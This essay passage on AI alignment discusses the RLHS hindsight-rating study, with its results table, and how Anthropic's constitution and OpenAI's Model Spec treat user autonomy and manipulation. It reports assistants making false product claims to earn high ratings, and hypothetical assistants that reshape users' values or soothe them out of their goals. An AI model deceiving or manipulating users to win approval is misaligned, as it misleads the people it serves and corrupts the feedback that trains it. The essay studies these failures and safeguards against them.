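One safeguard, tested in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), changes when people give the ratings that train an AI. Developers often ask for a rating straight after a conversation, so the rater has to guess how the advice will turn out, and the AI can influence that guess. For example, a shopping assistant can earn a high rating by claiming that a television has a feature it lacks.

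Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation delays the rating until a model has simulated what happens next. The simulated customer chooses a product, learns whether it meets the requirement, and then rates the assistant. The simulation can use the AI's own model of the world, even an inaccurate one, as long as it doesn't depend on what the AI told the customer. A false claim about the product then can't improve the simulated outcome.

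Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses, with a larger language model playing the customer and simulating the outcome. They tested two shopping assistants on 200 people. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution, and had to find out from the assistant which products met it. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

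| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The usefulness score was −1 for a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, the score was higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one. People liked both assistants about equally at first, so the first rating gave almost no sign that one was leading people into bad purchases, but later ratings showed it clearly. This is good evidence that asking people after they know the outcome can make their approval more informative.

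But the experiment kept people's preferences fixed. The researchers told participants what to look for, and the assistant had no chance to persuade anyone that 8K resolution didn't matter. Their mathematical definition of a user's benefit also assumes that preferences don't change. The method therefore protects against false expectations about what will happen, but not against the assistants that worry us most, which can change how people judge what happens.

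A simulation of Bob's future would show him delighted with his conspiracy theories. If that simulated Bob gave the rating, training would reward the AI for converting him. The original Bob could instead give the rating after seeing how he would turn out, and he would presumably be horrified. This combines hindsight with initial reward, and it would protect both Bob and the Alice who asked for help with her health. But it would also bring back lock-in, since a person may reject a future self whose values she would have adopted for good reasons.

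Simulation also has practical limits. It is easy to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution, but not what one diet will do to Alice over twenty years. Liang and colleagues say that more complex situations with several stages will need simulations that adapt to the person and the context.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In *Claude's constitution*, from January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's choices, including ones it wouldn't make itself. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking for help, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. If it declines, it should say so, and it shouldn't do something else instead unless the person wants it to. Alice's assistant could therefore openly decline to order the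 burger, but it couldn't quietly send a salad. Given how little is at stake, it should probably order the burger.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), faithfulness doesn't mean obeying to the letter. In one of the Spec's examples, a user is comparing job offers, and the model may consider priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should check with someone when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection. In Alice's case, the model would ask her on Monday whether she still wants the burger.

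*Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why OpenAI doesn't want models to choose for themselves which instructions to obey. It argues that if models chose according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That argument concerns the good of society, but a model that decided what was good for each user would put the company in a similar position.

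OpenAI and Anthropic both use hypothetical endorsement, but mostly not to justify overriding a request. OpenAI treats doubt about whether a user would endorse a request as a reason to ask. Anthropic considers dependence on the AI acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, Claude needn't teach programming to someone who wants working code but has no wish to learn. Asking is the safer use of a prediction because the user can correct it immediately. Judging whether someone would endorse their dependence is riskier, because having relied on an assistant for a year may be part of the reason they endorse it.

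The constitution tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. This test would catch the soothing assistant early, when Alice would still have been horrified to hear what it was doing. It is less useful once she has become content and no longer minds. The test may also miss influence that works through accurate but selective information, because Claude might be comfortable disclosing it.

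The revised Model Spec addresses the problem partly by limiting what the model may infer about a user. Infobae reports that users can ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. The Spec also has new principles for strengthening people's capacity to understand, choose and act. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes the aim as helping users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. An assistant that soothed Alice out of a goal she had asked for help with would fail at that aim.

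These rules are more flexible than the formal ones because a model can follow them and still teach, advise and argue, which the ban on all influence would forbid. But they depend on the model to recognize its own manipulation, and a model that learned to win approval in training may be bad at this. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and CNA reports that OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec.
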